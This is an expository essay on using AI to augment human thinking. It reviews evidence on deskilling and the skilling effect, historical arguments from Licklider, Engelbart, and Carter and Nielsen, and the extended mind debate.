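# Using AI to extend human thinking: the case for augmentation, its limits and the evidence on skill loss

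## What augmentation means and how a change in ability is measured

Augmentation is the use of a tool to increase what a person can understand or do, with the person still doing part of the thinking. Computer scientists have pursued the idea since the 1960s. It matters more now because AI systems can write, calculate and argue in ordinary language, so people can usually choose between getting help with a task and having the AI do it. Making that choice every day for years may leave people more able than they were, or less. To find out which, researchers need to measure what a person can do with the tool separately from what the same person can do without it, because one can rise while the other falls.

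Augmentation is usually contrasted with automation, in which a machine does the task without the person. Someone who drafts a letter of complaint, asks a chatbot which sentences are unclear and then rewrites them is using AI as augmentation. A company that sets up a program to answer every such letter has automated the job. Cognitive outsourcing means giving a whole mental task to a machine and accepting its answer, as when the letter-writer asks the chatbot for a finished letter and sends it unchanged. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) contrasts outsourcing with tools that change how people think.

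AI companies publish figures on how common these patterns are. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, counts a conversation as augmentation when the user learns something, works on a task over several rounds or gets feedback. By this definition, 53 percent of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026 were augmentation, according to the trade publication PPC Land. But this figure doesn't measure ability, and a user may finish an "augmentation" conversation no more capable than before. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage records in general show researchers tasks, exchanges and outputs, but not whether the user could now do the job alone.

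Measuring a change in ability requires distinguishing assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the tool, from unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does it without the tool. A shopkeeper who adds up the day's takings on a calculator makes almost no mistakes, but may do much worse without it. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) made a similar distinction between effects "with" a technology, which appear only while someone is using it, and effects "of" the technology, which remain afterwards.

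Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. The standard definition, from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), is broad enough to cover tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner would reserve the term for cases where paper or a diagram holds information while the person goes on thinking. He would call it outsourcing when the person hands over the thinking itself, as he believes people do with AI. The distinction is useful, but where it falls depends on the task. A calculator, which Kirschner places among the ordinary tools, replaces nearly all the thinking in long division but very little of the thinking needed to decide whether a mortgage is affordable.

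Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, through lack of practice. For example, someone who once wrote decent French forgets the verbs after ten years of putting every French email through a translation program. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the practice tasks that would have taught it, as when a pupil puts every French exercise through the same program. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) suspect that never-skilling is harder to notice. A doctor who loses a skill performs worse than before, whereas a trainee who never had it has no earlier performance to compare with. They add that there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees, so in medicine it is still a prediction.

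### The person with the tool, or the person alone

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about which performance counts. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) argued for judging the person and the tool together. If a student of medieval history keeps careful, well-organised notes on 1066, most theories of learning credit the student only with what is in the student's head. Perkins would credit the "person-plus", the student together with the notebook. He bases this on what he calls the equivalent access hypothesis, which holds that thinking depends on what knowledge is within reach, in what form, and how readily the person can retrieve it, regardless of whether it is stored inside or outside the head.

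An engineer designing a bridge relies on tables of material strengths, drawings, design software and colleagues. Judging the engineer without these supports means studying a situation that hardly ever arises. Schools do roughly this at every examination, and Perkins objects that it is unlike life outside school and doesn't teach pupils to use supports well. Pupils don't learn this automatically. Students who got word processors mostly used them to fix spelling and print neat copies, and hardly ever to restructure what they had written.

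The argument applies easily to AI. If accountants will always have the system, a fall in what they can do without it matters about as much as a fall in what they can do without a pencil. According to an article from the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, the harms to memory and attention demonstrated so far for digital tools have been temporary, and there is no direct evidence of lasting damage. Perkins grants, however, that a well-indexed notebook is not fully equivalent to a well-stocked memory, and that some concern with what a person can do alone is justified.

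Those who give priority to what the person can do alone can accept most of this, but they reply that the person has to bring some ability to the pair, and that a tool which does the thinking may keep that ability from developing. Unlike the notebook, which held what the student had put there, a chatbot will supply an essay on 1066 to somebody who knows nothing about 1066. Fan argues that when earlier machines displaced workers, the next generation adapted through education, which moved on to the more demanding mental work that machines could not do, but that learners can now hand over that work too. Fan reports that in 574,740 student conversations with Claude, the kinds of thinking students delegated most were creating (39.8 percent) and analysing (30.2 percent). Fan says that nobody is measuring whether this has eroded skill across a population, and does not claim that it has.

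In the sharpest part of their reply, Tsim and colleagues argue that a trainee who knows too little cannot catch a plausible error in the AI's output, and may absorb it as knowledge. If so, the person-plus depends on the person's unassisted skill, and as that skill weakens, assisted performance will in time fall too. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also provides some direct evidence of loss. In an experiment with 585 people, AI help raised scores during the learning phase, but once the help was removed, those who had had it solved 71 percent of the final problems, against 77 percent in the control group. The difference is real but small, and it followed a short session rather than years of work.

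Both sides could be right, because they care about different quantities. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) presents both claims: people are often more capable with AI, and they may be less capable without it than they were before, though field evidence for that loss is still thin. The two sides still disagree about how often people will be without AI, and how far good work with it depends on skill they could only have built without it.

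### Four effects of assistance over time

In July 2026, Stanford researchers Wang and Baiocchi defined these quantities precisely in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They consider a trial in which N decision-makers, such as physicians, each make one decision at every time step t, with or without an algorithm's recommendation. A physician's history is a sequence of ones and zeros, with 1 for each decision made with the recommendation and 0 for each made without it. Ȳ_t(history) is the average outcome at time t if all N physicians had that history. Each effect is the difference between two such averages.

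| Effect | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ_t | Ȳ_t(1, …, 1, 1) − Ȳ_t(0, …, 0, 0) | Assistance on every decision up to and including t, against none at all |
| Immediate, δ_t | Ȳ_t(0, …, 0, 1) − Ȳ_t(0, …, 0, 0) | Assistance for the first time at t, against none at all |
| Habituation, Δ_t | Ȳ_t(1, …, 1, 1) − Ȳ_t(0, …, 0, 1) | Assistance all along, against assistance for the first time at t |
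| Skilling, λ_t | Ȳ_t(1, …, 1, 0) − Ȳ_t(0, …, 0, 0) | Assistance on every decision before t but not at t, against none at all |

The global effect, which most trials are implicitly designed to estimate, is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect (τ_t = δ_t + Δ_t). If δ_t is positive and Δ_t is negative, the algorithm helps at first but the benefit then shrinks, perhaps because physicians have begun to accept every recommendation or have grown tired of them and ignore them. None of these three effects measures how physicians work after the algorithm is removed.

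The skilling effect, λ_t, fills that gap by comparing physicians' unassisted decisions at time t, after they have used the algorithm, with the unassisted decisions they would have made had they never used it. Only the earlier use differs, so a negative λ_t means it made their own decisions worse and a positive λ_t means it made them better. Wang and Baiocchi call the negative case deskilling, but it also includes never-skilling, where people fail to gain skill they would otherwise have gained.

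The same physician can't be observed both with and without a history of assistance, so a trial has to assign physicians to different histories at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some physicians assistance throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. Comparing those who have just stopped with those who have not yet had assistance gives an estimate of λ_t. Many existing trials instead randomise each decision separately, so each person's history mixes assisted and unassisted decisions, and there is no straightforward way to recover the skilling effect. Of 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use.

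Wang and Baiocchi's mathematics assumes a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation. A chatbot instead produces free text that depends on the user's prompts, and it may adapt to the user. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge this and hold that the same concepts apply. λ_t is therefore a good definition of what to look for with chatbots, but the guarantees they prove for their estimates do not automatically apply.

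### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose two groups of office workers take a test, and both average 60 out of 100 working alone. One group then averages 80 with an AI system, an immediate effect of +20 points. After a month of daily use, this group takes an equally hard test without the AI and averages 52. The other group, which has done the same work all month without AI, has risen to 63.

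λ_t = 52 − 63 = −11

Testing only the AI group would show a loss of 8 points, from 60 to 52. The 11-point difference also includes the 3 points these workers would have gained from a month of ordinary practice.

Now suppose that the AI group still scores 80 with the tool at the end of the month. The global effect is then 80 − 63 = +17, so a manager looking at their output is right to think they do far better than they would have done without AI. On the day the system fails, they score 52, which is 11 points worse than if they had never used it. Their score falls 28 points that day, from 80 to 52, but this overstates the lost skill because 17 of those points are the benefit of having the tool.

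Before-and-after comparisons are least reliable for beginners. If novices (again invented) go from 20 to 35 in a course with AI and from 20 to 60 in the same course without it, a before-and-after study of the AI group would show a gain of 15, even though the skilling effect is −25. These comparisons can also make AI look worse than it is. If the later cases are harder, everyone's scores fall, and a study can wrongly attribute the drop to AI. For this reason, critics of the best-known colonoscopy study objected that the patients before and after differed, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts.

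### Control group, delay and transfer

A control group can also improve during a real experiment. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. Those who never asked for AI improved substantially from the first phase to the last. In the last phase they solved 3.86 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.42 for those who had used AI.

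That gap does not show a skilling effect, because participants chose whether to ask for help, and weaker solvers may have asked more. Only random assignment removes that doubt. The experiment gives stronger evidence against using assisted scores to predict unaided performance. On average, AI users' scores with the tool overstated their later unaided rate by 0.22 items a minute, while the scores of people working alone slightly understated theirs.

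A delay matters because a test straight after practice measures temporary performance as well as lasting learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance during practice was a poor guide to how much people retained. In one, by Rohrer and Taylor, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during practice than those who practised the four kinds in mixed order, but a week later the mixed group did better. With AI, an immediate test could overstate people's lasting ability by measuring knowledge that will fade within days, or understate it if they are only out of the habit of working alone and would soon recover.

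The test should also include new problems, because people who have seen an AI solve twenty problems may remember the solutions and score well if the test repeats them. Psychologists call the use of a skill in changed conditions "transfer". In a badminton study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, players who practised three serves in mixed order did worse in training than players who practised them one at a time, but later did better, even when serving from the side of the court where they had never practised. Fan defines unassisted capability to include both retention over time and transfer to unfamiliar problems.

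Even a trial with all of this measures the skilling effect of only one way of using one tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) attributes deskilling to how people interact with AI rather than to whether they have it. In its experiment, participants who got feedback meant to help them decide which work to hand over to the AI scored close to the no-AI control group on the unaided test, so their skilling effect would be near zero.

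## The argument that computers can change how people think

If the same AI system can build or erode skill depending on how people work with it, it matters which parts of the work people do themselves. Computer scientists were writing about this division of work before anyone owned a personal computer. They claimed that machines could do the drudgery that surrounds thinking, which few people would now dispute. They also made the bolder claim that a well-designed tool lets people think in ways they could not before, but sixty years later there is still surprisingly little measurement to support it.

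### Licklider's division of labour

In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept track of the hours he regarded as devoted to technical thinking. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) reports that he spent about 85 percent of them getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the figures comparable, and then saw what he wanted to know within seconds. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

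He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, judge the results and step in when something very unlikely happened. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations, plot the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It might also suggest a course of action, but its role in judging would be clearly secondary.

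In 1960, a computer user had to think the whole problem through in advance, take it to a programmer and wait days for a printout. Licklider wanted an exchange quick enough for trial and error, so that a person could start with a half-formed question and the computer could reveal flaws in the reasoning along the way.

His evidence was one man's diary, and he said the sample was inadequate. The diary also recorded only how the man spent his time. Someone who no longer plots graphs has more time to think, but won't necessarily think better, and may have been learning something from the plotting.

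Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that people would work in symbiosis with them for about 15 years first, though he said it might be 10 or 500. People already give AI much of the work he reserved for humans. In the figures Fan reports on student conversations with Claude, students most often delegated creating and analysing, which is close to the reverse of Licklider's division.

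### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), wanted more than to save a researcher's time. He started from the observation that nobody deals with a complex problem using the bare mind. People get through it in small steps, and he named four "augmentation means" that make the steps small enough:

- Artifacts are physical objects, including those people use to handle symbols, such as a pencil or a typewriter.
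- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols attached to them.
- Methodology covers the methods, procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work on a problem.
- Training brings the person's skill with artifacts, language and methodology to the point where they are of practical use.

Engelbart called a person working with tools an H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. His example was writing a memo, which consists of planning, developing the subject, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these consists of smaller processes, down to single pencil strokes. The writer also needs what Engelbart called an executive capability to call on the right process at the right moment. Some processes happen entirely in the person, some entirely in the machine, and many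 involve both. In these terms, somebody who asks a chatbot for a finished memo and sends it unread has moved almost all of the processes into the machine.

Because each process depends on others, Engelbart held that improving one part helps only when the other parts change as well. He imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could copy any line of an old draft into a new one, roughly a word processor with cut and paste. Besides speeding up typing, it would let a writer put down thoughts freely and sort them out afterwards, and follow more complicated lines of thought. The writer might also find it worth keeping files of material that were too much trouble before. These new methods would create uses for other low-level abilities that had gone unused. Engelbart concluded that researchers should redesign the system as a whole and test it by experiment, since no existing theory could predict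 how the parts would interact.

The later history of the word processor fits this fairly well. The students Perkins described used it mainly to tidy up their writing. They had a new artifact but still wrote by the old method, and apparently nobody had trained them in another.

Engelbart ran one experiment, in which he made writing harder because that was easier than improving it. He tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower and less precise, and that the writing was larger when the writer hurried. He then asked what would have become of record-keeping, government and long written arguments if people had never had a handier pencil. He hypothesized that the physical means people have for handling symbols affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. The experiment shows only that a clumsy pencil slows writing down. The rest is a plausible thought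 experiment, and Engelbart treated the hypothesis as unproved.

Engelbart's goal was also ambiguous. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) counts both better or quicker comprehension and better or quicker solutions as augmentation, so a tool that delivered solutions without comprehension would satisfy half the definition. He did not claim to raise anyone's native intelligence. On his account, the person and tools together become more intelligent, an idea Perkins called "person-plus" thirty years later. Yet he assumed that the key step in solving a hard problem would come from the person's own understanding, and that the purpose of all the earlier work was to build that understanding. This was a safe assumption in 1962, but once an AI can take the key step itself, people can get solutions without comprehension. Later writers disagree about what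 to do then.

### Carter and Nielsen: outsourcing or transformation

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen describe two views of computers in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. In the outsourcing view, a computer is an oracle that answers questions, such as what the best move is in a game of Go. In what they call the cognitive transformation view, a computer gives people new operations and representations, which people absorb and use in their own thinking. A practised Photoshop user, for example, has thoughts about layers and clone stamps that nobody could have had before the program existed.

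The argument's best evidence is historical, and much of it predates computers. Descartes showed in 1637 how to express geometry as algebra. In the 1940s Richard Feynman drew diagrams for calculations that Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichirō Tomonaga did in conventional algebra. The two approaches were mathematically equivalent. Feynman's diagrams mystified his audience at a 1948 workshop, but physicists came to find them more powerful than the algebra. If a new notation makes the same theory easier to use, it has changed how people think.

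Carter and Nielsen built a font-design tool to argue that AI could supply new representations of this kind. A single character, or glyph, on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. Their neural network produces the whole glyph from just 40 numbers, known as latent variables. They trained the network on more than 50,000 fonts from the web until it could closely reproduce any of them from some choice of the 40 numbers. Forty numbers can't record every pixel separately, so the network has to use regularities in how fonts look. As a result, it can also draw plausible fonts that were not in the training set.

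To make a control for boldness, the tool takes a handful of bold fonts and a handful of non-bold ones, finds the *z* of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

*b* = (average *z* of the bold fonts) − (average *z* of the non-bold fonts)

new glyph = *g*(*z* + α*b*)

Here *b* is the bolding direction and α is how far the user moves along it. A positive α makes the glyph bolder and a negative one makes it lighter. As an invented example, suppose there were only two latent variables, and the bold fonts averaged (0.9, 0.2) and the others (0.3, 0.2). Then *b* is the difference, (0.6, 0). With α = 0.5, a font at (0.1, 0.7) moves to (0.4, 0.7), and the network draws the glyph for that point.

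Subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common but keeps all the differences between them, including unintended ones. In some models of faces, adding a "smile" direction also made the faces look more feminine, because women in the training pictures smiled more often than men.

When the font tool thickens a capital A, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps open the enclosed space at the top, which would soon fill in if the tool simply thickened the lines. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible. Users can also make their own controls. For example, they can create a serif control by dragging five to ten fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) into one box and five to ten without into another. Carter and Nielsen expect users to absorb such operations and begin to think in them.

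Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that the tool often leaves the tail off a capital Q, and that glyphs far along the bolding direction have rough edges and fading serifs. Designers follow different rules when making serif and sans-serif fonts bold, so a single direction probably can't work for both. Carter and Nielsen expected better methods to replace theirs within a few years.

More seriously, they report no test of whether anyone came to think differently. They call their criterion subjective and difficult to measure, and propose a long-term test of whether creators widely use such tools and develop remarkable new styles with them. New styles would be better evidence than wide use, since people can widely use a tool, such as a calculator, without coming to think differently. Moreover, physicists had to work to learn Feynman's diagrams, whereas moving a slider takes no learning.

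### Victor's objection

The interface designer Bret Victor read a draft of the essay and opposed it in *Is this the civilization we really want?* (2017). According to the draft, the model had inferred the principle of preserving enclosed space, and the interface made this principle available to the user. Victor asked whether the user was getting the bolded font or knowledge of the principle. Someone can move the slider, get a well-made A and never notice why it is well made. In his view, the most important question about a tool is "does it grow the person?", and a tool augments intelligence only if it leaves the person with a better understanding of the subject.

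Victor borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Alan Kay. A bicycle amplifies the rider's muscle power, while a car lets the muscles weaken, and Kay thought most computers were marketed as the equivalent of cars. Victor also cited the sociologist Sherry Turkle's observations of students and practitioners who worked faster with computational tools but understood less and made egregious mistakes.

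The published essay kept the sentence that Victor had questioned but dropped the word "automatically". It concedes that the principle is only implicit in the model and that a better interface would make it explicit. Part of the disagreement is factual, and a small trial could settle it. Some people would use the font tool for a month, and then they and a comparable group who had never used it would embolden an unfamiliar letter by hand. If the tool's users kept the enclosed spaces open more often, the tool would have taught them something. Neither side reports having tried this.

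No such trial would settle the whole disagreement. Victor thinks that choosing among generated fonts is selection and not creation, and that real invention means going beyond what already looks natural, while the tool keeps people within that range. Carter and Nielsen reply that much everyday craft recombines good existing practice. They accept that some models can only recombine, but hope that more powerful ones might lead people to new principles.

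### Krakauer's test: take the tool away

In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, turned the same worry into a test by asking what remains when the tool is gone. Expert abacus users no longer need the beads because they can use a mental abacus. Krakauer called such tools complementary, and included slide rules and maps among them. He called calculators and satellite navigators competitive, because they make people more capable while they have them, but when people lose them they are "no better than when we started".

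This is close to the distinction between a positive skilling effect and none, but Krakauer compares people with their own past selves rather than with people who practised without the tool. His competitive tools could therefore do more harm than his definition implies, especially to beginners. Measuring that harm would take experiments, which his essay doesn't include.

The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, finds the two-way split too simple. He thinks far better with a notepad and pen than without them. He can't replace them with a mental copy, as the abacus expert can, but they don't do his thinking for him either. Some philosophers would even call the notepad part of his mind. Danaher also draws on the psychologist Donald Norman, who argued that tools change which tasks the mind has to do. A person with a to-do list no longer has to recall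 what needs doing, but has to write the list, keep it and remember to look at it. It may then be worth losing one ability to gain another, as it was with writing, which Plato's Socrates expected to ruin people's memories.

But Danaher doesn't think the example of writing settles the matter. People who stopped memorising found other mental work to do, but if machines come to do every kind of mental work better than people do, there may be none left for people to take up. Even then, Carter and Nielsen would see a point in augmentation, because people value learning to play chess well even though machines play it better.

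Krakauer's test is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a calculator, because the same program can explain a method or just give the answer. Whether the chatbot is complementary depends on what the user asks and what they do with the reply.

### Current versions of the argument

Since 2022 people have applied the idea to economics, AI safety and software design. Of the main current versions, only Microsoft's programme is backed by controlled experiments. The others are still arguments and proposals.

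In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson is concerned more with pay and power than with understanding. He argues that machines that imitate people can replace them, and that workers who can be replaced lose bargaining power to whoever controls the machines. Machines that let people do new things also raise output, but they still require workers, who can therefore insist on a share. Brynjolfsson believes that engineers, executives and policymakers all lean too far towards replacement, and he points out that American tax law favours capital over labour. He proposes changing those incentives. This would give companies reason to build more tools that require a person, but those tools would not necessarily improve the person's thinking.

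Cyborgism, proposed in 2023, comes from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment researchers hoped to hand much of their work to automated assistants. Cyborgism's proponents feared that an AI good enough for that job would be the kind of goal-directed agent they were worried about. They proposed that a human researcher instead steer a language model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Their main example, a tool called Loom, displays many possible continuations of a text as the branches of a tree. The researcher follows one branch, prunes others, edits the text, and goes back to try again. The researcher provides all the direction, much as Licklider wanted, and with practice is supposed to get a feel for how the model behaves.

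The proponents set out three ways this could go wrong:

- It may simply not work, or not well enough to matter. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and without quick feedback from users they could spend their time building useless tools.
- It may advance dangerous AI directly, because usefulness and autonomy tend to rise together. A missile becomes more accurate if it can steer itself. A record of how people steer a model is likewise good material for automating the steering.
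- It may help the wrong people. Tools that speed up safety research could equally speed up the work of making AI more powerful, and this is where the proponents are most worried.

The fullest account of the method in use comes from an enthusiast who spent months working intensively with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The user judged that this had not been massively helpful for alignment research directly, but had taught them a lot about language models. That is a gain in knowledge of a sort, but it is self-reported and has no comparison group.

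A looser agenda, "AI for human reasoning", would start with people's difficulties. Its supporters choose an audience, such as the general public or a group with special influence, and look for where its reasoning works poorly, anywhere from noticing a problem to planning and acting together. They then ask what software would help, which need not be a chatbot. They worry about misuse, because software that helps citizens coordinate would also help a cartel. So far the agenda is a way of choosing what to build, and its supporters cite no measured improvement in anyone's reasoning.

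### Microsoft's Tools for Thought

Microsoft Research's *Tools for Thought* team designs AI tools meant to make their users think. It also helped organise workshops on the subject in 2025 and 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) brings together the ideas from the first workshop, which had 56 participants and 34 papers. Some of the designs challenge the user with criticism or questions. Others provide a structure for making sense of material, turn information into another form, or work through emotion and motivation. Most help people reason forwards to their own solution, instead of backwards from a finished one as they do with the usual assistant.

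The team's "provocations" are an example of the challenging kind. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 spreadsheet users to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. An AI suggested criteria, and half the participants also saw a short critique beside each suggestion, for instance that a more detailed proposal does not guarantee success. If the critiques made people think for themselves, their shortlists should have differed more from one another.

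The shortlists differed more with provocations than without them. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them for the charities, and 0.55 against 0.77 for the films. But more varied shortlists are not necessarily better, each group had only six people, and the differences were not statistically significant. Questionnaires on reflection showed no significant effect either. The recordings and interviews did contain signs of critical thinking, which Drosos and colleagues regard as their main result. They also acknowledge that, as researchers invested in critical thinking, they risked favouring the provocations.

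A larger experiment found a clearer effect. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance (uncritical acceptance of the AI's output) the most, without adding to the mental load. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, however, so users' opinions are a poor way to find out which tools make them think.

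This gain in how well people judge AI output was measured only while the AI and its questions were on the screen. It also corrects a fault that AI assistance introduced. Neither experiment tested whether participants later reasoned better alone, which is what Victor and Krakauer would want to know.

A precursor to the provocations had a longer-lasting effect. In earlier work on computer-assisted learning, Salomon had students answer occasional questions while they read, such as what image they had formed from the text. Drosos and colleagues report that this produced an enduring improvement in reading comprehension. It is the closest thing to proof in this line of work that a computer can make people think better, and the students still did the reading and answering themselves. Trials of tutoring designs have begun to test whether AI can do the same for learners.

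The question is still open for adults at work. In *Tools for Thought*, their proposal for the second workshop, Zhang, von Felten and colleagues (2026) invited participants to define a good cognitive outcome and work out how to measure it, and suggested studies that follow people over time. They also expect resistance, because tools that make people stop and think slow them down, while 96 percent of top executives in one survey they cite expected AI to boost productivity.

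## Whether an AI system can be part of a person's mind

Victor and Krakauer judge a tool by what remains in the person once the tool is gone. This assumes that the person and the tool are separate, which some philosophers deny. According to the extended mind thesis, an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind, just as a piece of the brain is, if the person uses it in the right way. Perkins wanted to give the student credit for the notebook, but under this thesis some of the notebook's contents are even among the student's beliefs. If an AI system could also be part of a person's mind, testing the person without it would mean testing them with part of their mind missing.

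### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They regard the implant's work as thinking, just like turning the shape in the imagination. But the button performs the same computation outside the skull, and to say that its location stops this from being thinking would assume the point in dispute.

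Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers next apply this reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

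We say that Inga remembers the address, not that she believes it is in her memory and looks it up there. Otto uses his notebook with as little thought, which answers the objection that he believed only that the address was in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, whose brain and body are identical to Otto's but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, the difference in what they believe can't be in their heads.

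Most things that people consult don't qualify. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, restates the conditions:

- **Availability:** the resource is reliably at hand and the person typically uses it. Otto won't answer "I don't know" until he has looked in the notebook.
- **Endorsement:** the person accepts what it supplies more or less automatically, with about as much trust as they would give a clear memory.
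- **Access:** the person can easily get at the information when they need it.

Another condition in the 1998 paper was that the person had consciously endorsed the information in the past and recorded it for that reason. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. A book in a home library fails the test. Other people usually fail it too, but Clark and Chalmers allow exceptions, such as a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals.

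### Taking the tool away

If the thesis is right, a thief who takes Otto's notebook does something close to injuring him. Clark and Chalmers compare removing the external part of a system made up of a person and a tool to removing part of the brain, because both reduce the person's abilities. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, describe a moral consequence of the thesis without endorsing it. Tearing out the page with the museum's address just as Otto was about to set off might infringe his right to mental integrity, as altering Inga's brain to make her forget the address would.

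The idea that a tool can be part of a person's mind also complicates exams. An examiner who took away Otto's notebook and concluded that he didn't know where the museum was would have tested the wrong thing. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold suggest that as AI tools become more closely integrated with their users, taking the tools away for a college exam will become harder, and perhaps even unethical.

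Clark and Chalmers discuss the view that the real mind is the set of abilities a person can bring to any task anywhere, and they concede that this portable set is of interest in its own right. They answer that a resource needs to be reliable, wherever it is. Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep, and Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, but neither gap matters if the information is there when they need it. Clark and Chalmers admit that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it. Whether an AI system is available when needed depends on practical matters such as outages and exam rules.

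### The pencil that thought

Adams and Aizawa, the best-known critics of Clark's view, open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by jokingly asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer they attribute to Clark is "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that something coupled to a mind is therefore part of it. Two things can affect each other closely without one being part of the other. For example, the nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

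Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers agree on their meaning, whereas the contents of Inga's memory don't depend on such agreement for their meaning. They add that human memory has regularities, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items in a list best, and see no reason to expect the same of notebooks.

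In a reply quoted by the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Clark finds the question of whether a pencil is cognitive almost unintelligible. He thinks it makes no more sense to ask this of a single neuron. To address conventional meaning, he imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. He argues that people would surely call this memory, even though the words get their meaning by convention. He also suspects that processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from processes that involve a notebook.

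The charge of fallacy is the weaker part of the objection. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the role of memory, not merely because he always carries it. They used the conditions to describe when something plays that role. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they would add a requirement that the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. That would seem to exclude someone who sends a chatbot's letter unread and then blames the chatbot for the mistakes.

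The demand for an account of what makes a process cognitive is harder to meet, but Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established one. Some of their evidence is also out of date. To show that brains process information in a special way, they pointed out that brains could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers could not. Computers now do both. Adams and Aizawa could still answer that computers do these things differently from brains, but they would need other evidence to show it.

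### Clark's view of generative AI

Clark applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is people's basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in resources from outside the body, and that recognising this should change how they see both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, the unaided brain is the wrong baseline for measuring decline, because human thinking has never depended on the brain alone. Clark and Chalmers had already argued that children's brains develop around language and the other aids they learn with.

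Most people used to remember phone numbers and now store them on a smartphone. *Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020) calls this "uploading", because the task has passed from individuals to their shared surroundings, which the next generation inherits. Uploading saves the brain effort, but the resulting behaviour works only in those surroundings.

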